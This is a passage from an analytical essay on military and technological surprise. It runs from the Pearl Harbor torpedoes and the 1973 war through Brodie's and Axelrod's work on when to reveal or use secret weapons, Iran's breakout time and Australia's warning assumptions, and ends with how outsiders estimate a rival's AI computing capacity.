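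Japan had faced the same difficulty. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015) recounts that in a 1939 exercise Japanese torpedoes stuck in the mud of a shallow bay. A naval officer then listed the harbours where this would matter, including Pearl Harbor. By the summer of 1941, pilots had reduced the torpedoes' dive to about 66 feet by flying very low and slowly, but this was still too deep.

Japanese engineers solved the problem by stopping the torpedo from rolling as it fell. A torpedo has horizontal rudders that can pull its nose up as soon as it enters the water. But if it has rolled onto its side, they steer it sideways, and if it is upside down, they drive it deeper. The engineers added small fins, controlled by a gyroscope, that kept the torpedo upright in the air. In tests that September, the modified torpedo dived about 39 feet. In a final trial by three crews, one torpedo still hit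 the bottom. The carrier Akagi waited behind for the last batch and joined the rest of the fleet two days before they sailed for Hawaii.

The American conclusion about Pearl Harbor was still correct in June, when Ingersoll wrote, because no Japanese torpedo could yet have worked there. A spy could then have reported that Japan was working on the problem, but not that it had succeeded. The Americans erred by treating a limit on existing torpedoes as if it would last.

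Taranto should have made the Navy more cautious about relying on the depth limit for torpedoes, because it showed that an attacker could get round the limit with a fairly simple addition. The British had used a wire that held up the torpedo's nose as it fell, a different device from the Japanese one. But the Navy mainly noted how deep the water at Taranto was. Correll (2017) writes that the raid confirmed that Admiral Yamamoto's idea for Pearl Harbor could work, though Yamamoto was already thinking about it. Correll also calls the two harbours about equally deep, which the Navy's figures contradict.

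### Egypt's plans in 1973

*Prediction and Intelligence* explains that Israel's defence doctrine depends on early warning because the country has a small standing army and large reserves. In 1973 the head of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, promised 48 hours' notice of an Arab attack. According to Gawrych's US Army history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, all of Israel's war plans relied on that promise.

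Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a major war until it had the air power to challenge the Israeli air force and strike deep inside Israel. It expected this to take about two more years, and it did not expect Syria to fight without Egypt. Israelis later called these beliefs "the conception".

Israel's assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had a stronger air force had once described Egyptian thinking fairly well. In January 1972 most of Egypt's senior commanders told President Anwar Sadat that they were not ready for war, and the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, stressed the weakness of the air force. But Sadat wanted only a limited war. He thought the United States would have to take negotiations seriously if his army could cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles. He dismissed Sadiq that October. Israeli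 intelligence was right that Egypt's air force was weak, but it did not realize that Sadat was now willing to attack without a stronger one.

Historians disagree about what happened when Israel feared an attack in the spring of 1973. Gawrych writes that the government called up some reservists at great cost, against Zeira's advice, and that commanders questioned him less in October because no attack had followed. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* argues that those reservists were called up for the Independence Day parade, and that Israeli leaders were already taking the danger seriously because aircraft from Libya and Iraq had reached Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for war. If that is right, the expense of a false alarm explains less of the October failure than many accounts suggest. Zeira's reputation may still have mattered, because he had correctly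 predicted peace. He may also have been lucky, since the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) suggests that Egypt held back in the spring because it hoped for results from diplomacy.

*Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) recounts that an American review two months after the war called that autumn's intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". Egypt disguised its preparations as an annual exercise and announced on 4 October that it was sending 20,000 soldiers home. Its brigade commanders learned of the attack only that day, and its platoon commanders six hours before it began. Late on 4 October, Israel discovered that Soviet aircraft were coming to evacuate the families of Soviet officials. This shook Zeira, but he returned to the conception. At about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October, he gave a definite warning that the attack would come at 6 p.m. It began just after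 2 p.m., while the reserves were still mobilising.

### The Sagger and the SA-6

The Sagger is an anti-tank missile with a range of about a mile, which an infantryman steers through a thin wire. According to *Prediction and Intelligence*, Israel knew of the weapon but misunderstood what it could do. On 6 and 7 October, Israeli tanks attacked Egyptian infantry without infantry support, as they had done successfully in 1967. On 8 October, a tank battalion charged into an ambush and lost nearly all its tanks. About half of the 293 tanks Israel had in the Sinai at the start of the war were out of action within 36 hours.

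Israeli officers could believe every report about the Sagger missile, including its range, and still not work out what hundreds of Saggers would do to tanks that had no infantry or mortars to suppress the men firing them. The army had neglected infantry and mortars since 1967 because tanks and aircraft had won that war so quickly.

Israel made a similar mistake about water pumps. It had raised a sand wall along the canal and expected Egypt to need at least 24 hours to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead. Clearing one gap with explosives and a bulldozer took five or six hours, even without enemy fire. A young Egyptian officer suggested washing the sand away, and the army cut the time to two hours with British and German pumps. The Israelis apparently did not recognize the pumps' importance when Egypt used them in training.

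The SA-6 anti-aircraft missile was mounted on a vehicle, so it could move forward with tanks. According to Gawrych, Egypt's older SA-2 and SA-3 missiles took at least nine hours to move. Egypt used all three, along with lighter missiles and guns, to protect its troops at the canal. The CIA judged that Arab air defences succeeded mainly by disrupting Israeli attacks. Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967, but its pilots could not support the ground forces as they had in that war.

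According to the CIA study, tanks accounted for at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war, so the Sagger may have been less effective than its reputation suggests. But that figure covers the whole war and may understate the missile's effect in the first days, when Egyptian infantry were fighting before most of their tanks had crossed.

The missing warning made the missiles more dangerous. Israel's air force had planned to spend the promised 48 hours of warning attacking the enemy's air defences while the reserves mobilised. Instead, it had to support the troops on the ground while the missiles were still working. However, The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) reports that the air force's plans ignored the dense missile batteries along the canal, and argues that the first battles might have gone no better with a timely warning.

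### Comparing the four failures

The table applies the four questions from the start to both attacks and to the weapons used in them.

| | Attack on Pearl Harbor | Shallow-water torpedo | Egypt's attack | Sagger and SA-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim needed to learn | Japan's choice of target and date | Whether Japan could make a torpedo dive less deeply | That Sadat would fight without a strong air force, and when | The effect of massed Saggers; how far missiles such as the SA-6 could protect an army without a strong air force |
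| How long the threat took to develop | Most of 1941; the fleet sailed 11 days before the attack | About two years, with success in the last three months | About a year; the leaders fixed the date two weeks ahead | Years of deliveries and training |
| Whether the enemy could change the outcome after the estimate | Yes, by recalling the fleet | Yes, but only by solving an engineering problem | Yes, by postponing | Partly, by changing numbers and positions |
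| How the victim found its mistake | At once | At once, but it misunderstood the device until after the war | Hours before, with the wrong time | In the first days of fighting |

Even after an obvious defeat, the victim of a new weapon may not understand how it worked. When the US Navy examined torpedo fragments after the Pearl Harbor attack, it credited the torpedoes' success to the large wooden fins at the tail, which Japan had already been using since about 1937 to stop torpedoes wobbling. American investigators learned the importance of the small anti-roll fins after the war, when they interviewed Japanese engineers.

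The two mistakes also called for different precautions. Torpedo nets would have protected some of the ships at Pearl Harbor, and infantry trained to fight beside tanks would have helped Israel, whenever the attack came. Full air patrols around Hawaii or a mobilised Israeli reserve would have been effective only for a limited time, so commanders needed to know roughly when to order them. A correct estimate of capability can therefore be useful for years, although it can also become outdated, as the Navy's figure for torpedoes did.

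The errors about technology and intentions were more closely connected in 1973 than in 1941. Israel inferred Egypt's intentions from Egypt's weakness in the air, so failing to see how missiles could partly replace aircraft also made war look unlikely. Kimmel's officers believed that Japan could raid Hawaii even without the torpedo. A correct report about it might have led them to install nets without changing their view that Japan would strike elsewhere.

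Officials read the rumour from Tokyo, Ingersoll's letter and the reports of mobilisation in Egypt, and carried on much as before. Betts and Bonen would both have recognised this as a shared cause of the failures, but it doesn't explain everything. Kimmel never saw the decoded orders to Japanese agents, and the Navy had no report of the anti-roll fins. Persuading leaders to believe their intelligence could not have filled these gaps, but sharing the orders and collecting more intelligence on the torpedo could have helped.

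### Finkel's case for recovery

Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel who headed his army's ground doctrine department, thinks armies rely too much on prediction. Force planners have to guess what the next battlefield will look like, and the enemy changes its plans in response. He would rather planners assume that some weapon or tactic will surprise them and prepare to recover quickly. This resembles Kott's advice about spare equipment and varied skills, but Finkel gives more weight to habits of thought and command.

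He looks for several kinds of flexibility. An army needs a doctrine that allows more than one way of fighting, units and equipment that can take on new tasks, commanders who are free to improvise, and a way of passing lessons quickly from one unit to the rest. He then grades the recovery. At best, the army overcomes the surprise completely and devises a response of its own. Below that, it neutralises the damage without such a response, or only reduces the damage. An army that cannot even reduce the damage has failed.

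*On Flexibility* tests its argument on seven cases of surprise. Germany recovered from the surprise of the T-34 tank and of British chaff, and Israel recovered from that of the Sagger anti-tank missile and of anti-aircraft missiles. The three failures are France's defeat by German armour in 1940, Britain's slow response to German armour later in the war, and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan. Raphael Marcus, who reviewed the book, found the argument convincing but wanted more cases from guerrilla wars.

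The CIA study supports Finkel on the Sagger. Within days, Israeli tank formations assigned one crew to watch for launches so the others could take cover. Tanks also fired at the launch point, because the missile usually goes astray if the man steering it flinches or ducks. The best answer was to put infantry back beside the tanks. Officers improvised most of this with equipment they already had.

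But Finkel seems to have chosen his cases partly by whether the army recovered, and then traced the results to flexibility. Suppose that 100 armies suffer a surprise, half of them are flexible, and 60 per cent of the flexible armies recover, against 40 per cent of the rigid ones. An author could then easily find seven cases that fit the theory, because 30 flexible armies would have recovered and 30 rigid ones would have failed. In a random draw of four recoveries and three failures, all seven would fit only about 3 per cent of the time. Seven matching cases are therefore strong evidence only if the author chose them without regard to whether they fit the theory, and judged each army's flexibility without being influenced by how it had fared.

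Finkel's evidence is stronger because he includes failures. The harder problem is that factors other than adaptability can explain a recovery. On 14 October 1973 Egypt's armour left its prepared positions and reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day. Israeli ground forces then crossed the canal and destroyed missile batteries, which helped Israeli aircraft. Israel's adaptability contributed to both results, but so did Egypt's decision to advance, which Israel did not control. Finkel was also judging his own army, and both Israeli cases count as successes.

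### Recovery after a first strike

Quick adaptation helps most when the enemy has to keep using a weapon to do its damage. Suppose a new missile destroys 5 per cent of an army's remaining tanks each day. An army that finds a countermeasure in 4 days loses about 19 per cent of its tanks, and one that takes 20 days loses about 64 per cent. If the enemy instead destroys 40 per cent in two hours and then withdraws, both armies lose 40 per cent, however fast they adapt.

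Pearl Harbor was much closer to the second situation. Ships' anti-aircraft guns were firing within five minutes, but the torpedo planes were already attacking at close range, and the Army got only four fighters into the air. No improvised countermeasure could have spread through the fleet in time. The United States recovered over the following months and years with forces that the raid had missed, including the aircraft carriers, which were away from the harbour. The Navy also returned six of the eight battleships to service. The shallow water, which the Navy had expected to keep torpedoes out, made the ships easier to salvage.

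Israel could adapt to the Sagger partly because the Sinai gave it room to lose ground. It had much less room on the Golan Heights, where Syria attacked at the same time. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had responded to a warning on 5 October by putting the regular army on high alert and sending more tanks to the Golan, although Zeira, his intelligence chief, still thought war very unlikely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* credits Elazar with managing the risk clearly but finds that he and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, misjudged how hard it would be for the regular army to hold. The reinforcements brought Israel's tanks on the Golan to 177 by noon on 6 October and gave the reserves time to arrive. Gawrych thinks Syria would certainly have captured the Golan without these reinforcements.

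## Weapons held in reserve and capabilities one step short of use

Japanese engineers got their shallow-water torpedo working less than three months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Other weapons are ready, or nearly ready, long before anyone uses them. A government may keep a finished weapon secret until it will be most useful, or stop just short of finishing one. In either case, most of the engineering is done, and finishing or using the weapon depends mainly on a decision. Such cases don't fit neatly under either technological surprise or surprise attack.

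### Chaff over Hamburg

By 1942 Britain and Germany both knew how to blind radar with chaff, bundles of metal strips dropped from aircraft. The strips return an echo much like an aircraft's, so the radar operator can no longer tell which echoes are bombers. The British called the strips Window and the Germans Düppel. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each side held back from using them for fear that the other would copy the idea. Armed Forces Journal's *Secret weapons & cyberwar* (2012) describes the two countries as unaware of each other's work, but by October 1942 British scientific intelligence had reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle.

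The British Chiefs of Staff had approved Window that April, but withdrew their approval after Lord Cherwell pointed out that the strips would also confuse the radar in night fighters, so German bombers could use them against British fighters. By then Window was common gossip in the RAF, and soon afterwards it inspired a cartoon in the Daily Mirror. Officials tried to counter the leak by spreading a rumour that the trials had failed.

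The argument for waiting weakened as Germany's bomber force shrank and Britain's grew. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers in its air offensive, and Germany apparently lost 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that chaff might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones in those months. In April officials recommended using Window, the British chaff, from 1 May, but they learned that the factories had made too little of it, in the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then decided to wait until after the invasion of Sicily. Churchill approved Window on 15 July, despite the doubts of the minister responsible for civil defence.

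On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and each crew dropped a bundle of chaff strips every minute on the way in. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and German controllers could not direct their fighters. Britain lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. At the 6.1 per cent rate of the previous six heavy attacks on the city, it would have lost about 48. By the fourth major raid, nine nights later, the loss rate had risen to 4 per cent, partly because German fighters had adapted. By then the raids had killed more than 30,000 people. Germany had few bombers left and made little effective use of chaff in return.

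Portal's figure probably overstates the harm done by waiting. From the first Hamburg raid to mid-November, Britain lost 4.1 per cent of the bombers it sent on major attacks against Germany, compared with 4.7 per cent in the previous campaign. The comparison is rough because the targets were different and losses might have risen without chaff. But most of the dramatic benefit came in the first few raids, and introducing chaff earlier would have used up that benefit sooner.

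Handel based his advice to assume that an enemy knows as much as oneself on Germany's experience with chaff. Germany had stopped its work on chaff for fear that the British would learn of it. In a passage that the National Academies quote, Handel called this an "ostrich-like irrational policy" that lost Germany the air battle over its own territory.

German officials knew what chaff could do and had started work on countermeasures before the first Hamburg raid, so the word "ostrich" is not quite fair. *Düppel considerations*, which paraphrases a wartime German timeline, lists a conference on defending against chaff in January 1942, a call for immediate action that October and an order to develop countermeasures in December. In January 1943 a test station recommended using the Doppler effect, which can distinguish fast-moving aircraft from drifting chaff. Engineers demonstrated a working device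 on 10 August, about two weeks after the raid. To have had countermeasures ready in time, officials needed to start work a few months sooner, which did not require knowing the date of the raid.

### Brodie on what to hide and what to show

In the early 1950s the American strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, asked when a government gains more by revealing a weapon than by hiding it. He found that secrecy about weapons was a recent habit. In the nineteenth century, engineering journals printed detailed drawings of the latest naval guns, and the German manufacturer Krupp invited foreign artillery experts to its test range. Admiral Tirpitz thought Germany could leave submarine experiments to richer countries, because everyone would soon have the results. By 1914 governments routinely hid new weapons, and Brodie thought they had given this policy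 as little thought as their earlier openness.

Brodie's rule for revealing weapons depends on how quickly an opponent can respond. Chlorine gas was easy to counter once soldiers had met it, so most of its value lay in the first attack. The owner of such a weapon should almost never reveal it beforehand. A long-range bomber takes years of engineering to match, so its owner loses less by revealing it and may frighten a rival into caution. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, similarly finds that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Brodie allowed for exceptions, though he thought them unlikely. For example, a government might reveal a simple device to make an enemy postpone an attack if the enemy would need several months to find a countermeasure.

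Brodie thought the most important secret about a large and complicated weapon was often that it existed. Once Hiroshima had shown every government that an atomic bomb would work, secrecy about the details could only slow the Soviet Union down, but he still considered it worthwhile. He criticised physicists who said there was no secret because the Russians would solve the problems sooner or later. He thought the delay could matter a great deal politically.

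Brodie's rule is awkward for intelligence services. If rivals follow it, the weapons they display will mostly be ones the defender can't counter quickly, and they will hide those it could counter in a few weeks if it knew about them.

A state can sometimes use a secret weapon without revealing it to the enemy. The proximity fuze was a small radio device that set off a shell as it passed close to its target. Brodie writes that for almost two years American forces used it only at sea, against aircraft, because shells that missed sank where nobody would find them. The fuze would have been very effective in land artillery, but it did not reach the land battle until December 1944, when Germany had little time left to copy it. Brodie thought this extreme caution was probably justified, given what a German version could have done to Allied bombers.

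Secrecy also has drawbacks for the side that keeps it. An Armed Forces Journal article rated about two dozen secret weapons and found that most made a useful but limited difference, often because the owner's forces had not learned to use them. In 1870 French gunners treated the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, as ordinary artillery and fired it from too far away. The ratings are subjective, as the article states, and Brodie points out that foreign officers had already inspected the mitrailleuse's design. France probably wanted to hide how many it was building. Brodie's own example is asdic, the British device for detecting submarines by sound. Its secrecy prevented any general debate about its limits, and Britain relied on it too much and built too few escort ships.

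### When to spend a surprise

In *The rational timing of surprise*, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) treated new weapons, broken codes and double agents as examples of one problem. Using any of them risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

A government that saves its deceptions for important occasions will behave predictably the rest of the time. Axelrod warned that leaders trying to predict its behavior may therefore be overconfident just when the stakes become large. He also thought that better means of observation might increase the potential for surprise. One possible reason is that a defender who has learned to trust a good source is easier to fool through it.

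Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed the argument into a model of when to exploit a secret flaw in a rival's computer system. The owner of such a resource needs to consider three things:

- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely various stakes are in future.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner does not use it.
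- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it.

The owner chooses a threshold and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that this happens in a given year, G the average gain when it does, and w a discount for having to wait a year. The value of the resource, V, is then:

V = p × (G + wSV) + (1 − p) × wPV

In a year when the stakes are high enough, the owner gains G and has a chance S of keeping the resource. In any other year, it gains nothing and has a chance P of keeping it. Solving for V gives:

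V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, and the discount and persistence are both 0.9. If stealth is 0.5 and the owner acts on a roll of 3 or more, p is 4/6 and G is 4.5. The numerator is 3 and the denominator is 0.19 + 0.24, so the resource is worth 6.98. The table gives the value for every threshold.

| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Value if stealth is 0.5 | Value if stealth is 0.2 |
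|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 4.66 |
| 3 | **6.98** | 4.92 |
| 4 | 6.76 | **4.95** |
| 5 | 5.91 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.39 |

The best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.5. When stealth is 0.2, the best threshold is 4, by a very small margin. Axelrod and Iliev's closest published example has the same persistence and a stealth of 0.45, and its best threshold is also 3.

Using the resource lowers its chance of surviving from P to S, which reduces its future value to the owner by w(P − S)V. With stealth of 0.5, that loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98, or about 2.5, so the owner should use the resource on a roll of 3. With stealth of 0.2, the loss is about 3.1, so the owner should wait for a higher roll.

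High persistence also favours waiting, because the owner loses little by saving the resource. If persistence is 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes. Axelrod and Iliev expect that as more people search for software flaws, each flaw will survive for less time and its owner will use it sooner.

Rare but very large stakes make waiting even more attractive. If the six faces of the die are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with stealth of 0.5, the owner should wait for one of the top two. It would then do nothing in two years out of three and attack only on important occasions. Axelrod and Iliev warn that a defender who judged its safety by the quiet years would be badly wrong.

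One of the model's test cases is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have found and repaired, so its persistence was probably low. It also disguised the damage and went undetected for 17 months, so its stealth was good. Under the model, the best time to use such a weapon is early, and the attackers apparently did use it early.

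Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's halt to exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports. Axelrod and Iliev argue that it wasted this power over the arrest of a trawler captain, because other countries then invested in their own supplies. But China's power survived its first use much better than they expected. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, some carmakers had to stop production.

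That mistake illustrates a weakness noted by a critic on a University of Kent blog when the model appeared: users must guess some probabilities and put a number on effects that nobody can measure. Axelrod and Iliev do offer some data, such as the finding that over three years other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two web browsers, which suggests high persistence. But their case studies mostly infer persistence and stealth after the event. To explain why China spied so freely when the stakes were moderate, they suggest that it expected either low persistence or high stealth. With that much freedom, the model could fit almost any behaviour. It is more useful for showing how each factor affects the timing of an attack than for predicting a date.

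Britain's main worry about using chaff was that Germany would copy the strips. The equation has no separate term for the harm from copying, so it has to be subtracted from the gain, G. In 1942 that harm looked large enough to justify waiting. By July 1943, on Portal's figures, it was 16 bombers, against a gain of 230.

### Iran's uranium

A latent capability is one that lacks only a decision and a short final step. The standard example is a country that could quickly make the material for a nuclear weapon. Breakout time is how long the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Turning the uranium into a working weapon takes longer, and estimates usually range from several months to more than a year.

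Breakout time can shrink to almost nothing because most of the work comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. To produce uranium that is 60 per cent uranium-235, centrifuges have to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms. To go from 60 per cent to the 90 per cent typical of weapons, they have to remove only about 4 more. (This ignores the uranium-235 lost along the way.)

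Under a 2015 agreement, Iran kept only a small stock of uranium enriched to less than 4 per cent, and American officials put its breakout time at about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had been measuring the stock. The agency counts about 42 kilograms as enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for about ten. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in May that breakout would probably take less than a week.

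Nobody could measure the intentions of Iran's leaders in this way. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government said it had evidence of secret work on a weapon and that waiting was too dangerous. The two governments largely agreed on how much uranium Iran had, but disagreed about what Iran had decided and how far its engineers had got with the weapon itself.

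The shrinking breakout time made that disagreement much more dangerous. Suppose inspectors visit a plant every two weeks and foreign governments need four weeks to agree on a response. If breakout takes a year, inspectors can detect it early enough to leave governments about 46 weeks to act after they agree. If it takes a week, the country could finish between two visits. Governments that can't count on noticing the decision in time may be tempted to destroy the capability first, even without evidence that the country has decided to use it.

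Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, so Iran could no longer enrich uranium at its former rate. But the strikes also made its capability harder to estimate. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in early July, and in November the agency still could not verify what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Breakout time now depended on whether Iran could recover that material and whether it had working centrifuges somewhere else. Before June, outsiders had known the size of the stock to within a few kilograms and argued about whether Iran would decide to build a bomb, but now they were unsure of both. The strikes may also have changed that decision, since they showed Iran's leaders the danger of approaching a bomb and gave them a new reason to want one.

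### Australia's ten years

Australia's old assumption of ten years' warning was an estimate of capability. In a speech published by the Australian Army (2026), the chief of the army traced its modern form to a 1986 government review, which found that no regional power could develop the means to threaten an invasion in less than ten years. Paul Dibb, who wrote that review, later helped explain why the assumption no longer held. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) finds the idea in secret planning documents as early as the 1970s. An invader would have needed ships, aircraft and transportable forces that no country in the region had. These were expensive, impossible to hide and slow to master, so Australia could keep a small core force and expand it when signs of a build-up appeared.

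The assumption also suited governments that wanted to spend less. The army chief compared it with Britain's Ten Year Rule, under which the cabinet, from 1919, planned on the basis that it would have ten years' warning of a major war. Britain dropped the rule in 1932 but then found rebuilding its forces much harder than cutting them, and it was still badly prepared when it went to war seven years later. A long warning therefore helps little unless a government acts on it early, and Betts thought most warnings fail at that step.

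In 2016 an Australian defence white paper still implied that a major attack was unlikely for about twenty years. Four years later the government abandoned even the ten-year assumption. Dibb and Brabin-Smith attribute this mainly to China, which now has the forces to put Australia at serious military risk and has become more willing to coerce its neighbours. Building those forces took decades, but "motive and intent can change relatively quickly". The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* likewise describes restraints on the use of force as eroding.

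The Strategist's *Australia needs a national centre for strategic warning intelligence* says Australia's warning time has collapsed from ten years to zero. Dibb and Brabin-Smith, more cautiously, expect a large operation to require preparations that Australia could notice, though the signs might be late and ambiguous. They think a cyberattack might come with little or no warning.

Distance also still protects Australia from some kinds of attack. Even with bases in the South Pacific, a Chinese force would have to protect long supply lines, and building the bases would give Australia warning. Distance offers much less protection against missiles and drones. The army chief mentioned the Shahed-136, a drone that costs as little as $50,000 and has a reported range of 2,500 kilometres. So Australia may still have years of warning of an invasion but very little of a smaller attack, a difference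 that a single figure for warning time does not show.

### What remains once the capability exists

A capability problem can become a timing problem only if the defender knows about the capability. An attacker that knows of a secret software flaw is already choosing when to exploit it, as in Axelrod and Iliev's model, but its target does not yet know the flaw exists. More information about the attacker's plans might not help the target much, because it would not know which system to repair.

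Timing also matters less to a defender who has a lasting countermeasure. If Germany had fitted its radar with a working defence against chaff by June 1943, the date of the first raid would hardly have mattered. In *The Challenge of Warning Time in the Contemporary Strategic Environment*, Dibb and Brabin-Smith recommend stronger deterrent forces partly because Australia would then depend less on judging a short warning correctly. But forces that are always ready are expensive, and unlike a defence against chaff, they only make an attack less attractive and do not remove the attacker's capability. Australia would therefore still have to watch for a change in China's intentions.

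A timing problem can also turn back into a capability problem. For several years before June 2025, the main question about Iran was whether its leaders would take the last step toward a nuclear weapon. After inspectors lost track of the uranium, foreign governments had to ask again what Iran had and where.

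## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI programme

No inspectors measure a rival's artificial intelligence as they measured Iran's uranium, so outsiders must rely on other evidence. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Many AI companies also publish papers about their models or let anyone use them. Despite this evidence, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised much of Washington in January 2025. Such surprises should be rare for a government that watches the evidence, if the argument from physics and industry holds for AI.

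### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek reported scores in mathematics and programming close to those of o1, a similar model from the American company OpenAI. Anyone could download R1's weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought.

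Langan Riekhof and Lin describe R1 as a shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers. Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the country's progress as it happened. They think officials missed it because they seldom talked to the researchers who followed such things. DeepSeek itself had given plenty of notice. It previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, and on 26 December it published a detailed report on V3, the model from which it made R1. According to the report, V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. (That left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, which many news stories overlooked.)

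A sceptic could have checked the claim about chip time with simple arithmetic. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run as:

6 × weights in use × pieces of text

DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours was believable a month before the stock market reacted to it. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, each a word or part of one, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip could do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10¹⁰ seconds, the chips could have done about 10²⁵. They therefore had to work at about a third of their maximum speed, which is normal for a large training run.

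Many observers had focused on the chips. The United States had restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The H800 calculates about as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data was on its way. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that programmers had known for decades how to tailor software to particular hardware, but that the practice fell out of favour as computing power became cheap. Outsiders assumed that better performance always required better hardware, and so misjudged what China could do. The CIA had made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium ore. The shortage was real but mattered less than analysts thought.

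Chips still mattered. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

People in the AI industry disagree about whether R1 was a surprising achievement. Dario Amodei, head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote within days that V3 was about what one would expect from the steady fall in costs, though he was also arguing for tighter export controls and so had a reason to play it down. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 130 days earlier. That gap was fairly typical, since other leading downloadable models have been between 64 and 175 days behind at release.

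These judgements all came after the event, and people often remember an event as more predictable than it was. Langan Riekhof and Lin's source for saying that researchers were calm is a collection of comments by Stanford academics, published about three weeks after the release. Still, the V3 report was public in December, and anyone who read it could have expected something like R1. As with Sputnik, the people who were shocked had not taken in the available evidence.

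### Estimating computing capacity

Outsiders can measure a rival's hardware better than any other part of its programme. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. The unit does not account for the links between chips, so an H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower connections.

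In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated the power capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so they bought satellite images and estimated each building's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in a given space as ordinary ones, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore left out other buildings at the site that looked almost the same but had few cooling towers.

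Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured "ghosts" of the fan blades, which suggested that the fans were turning. Satellites often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in several places. The pair concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

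Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the Horinger data centre. Cottier and Bye estimated this from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

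Satellite images also give early notice of new capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the site from land clearing in October 2023 to June 2025, when the first building, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents, was operating. Another building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect it to operate until early 2028. This supports Bonen's view that large projects are hard to hide.

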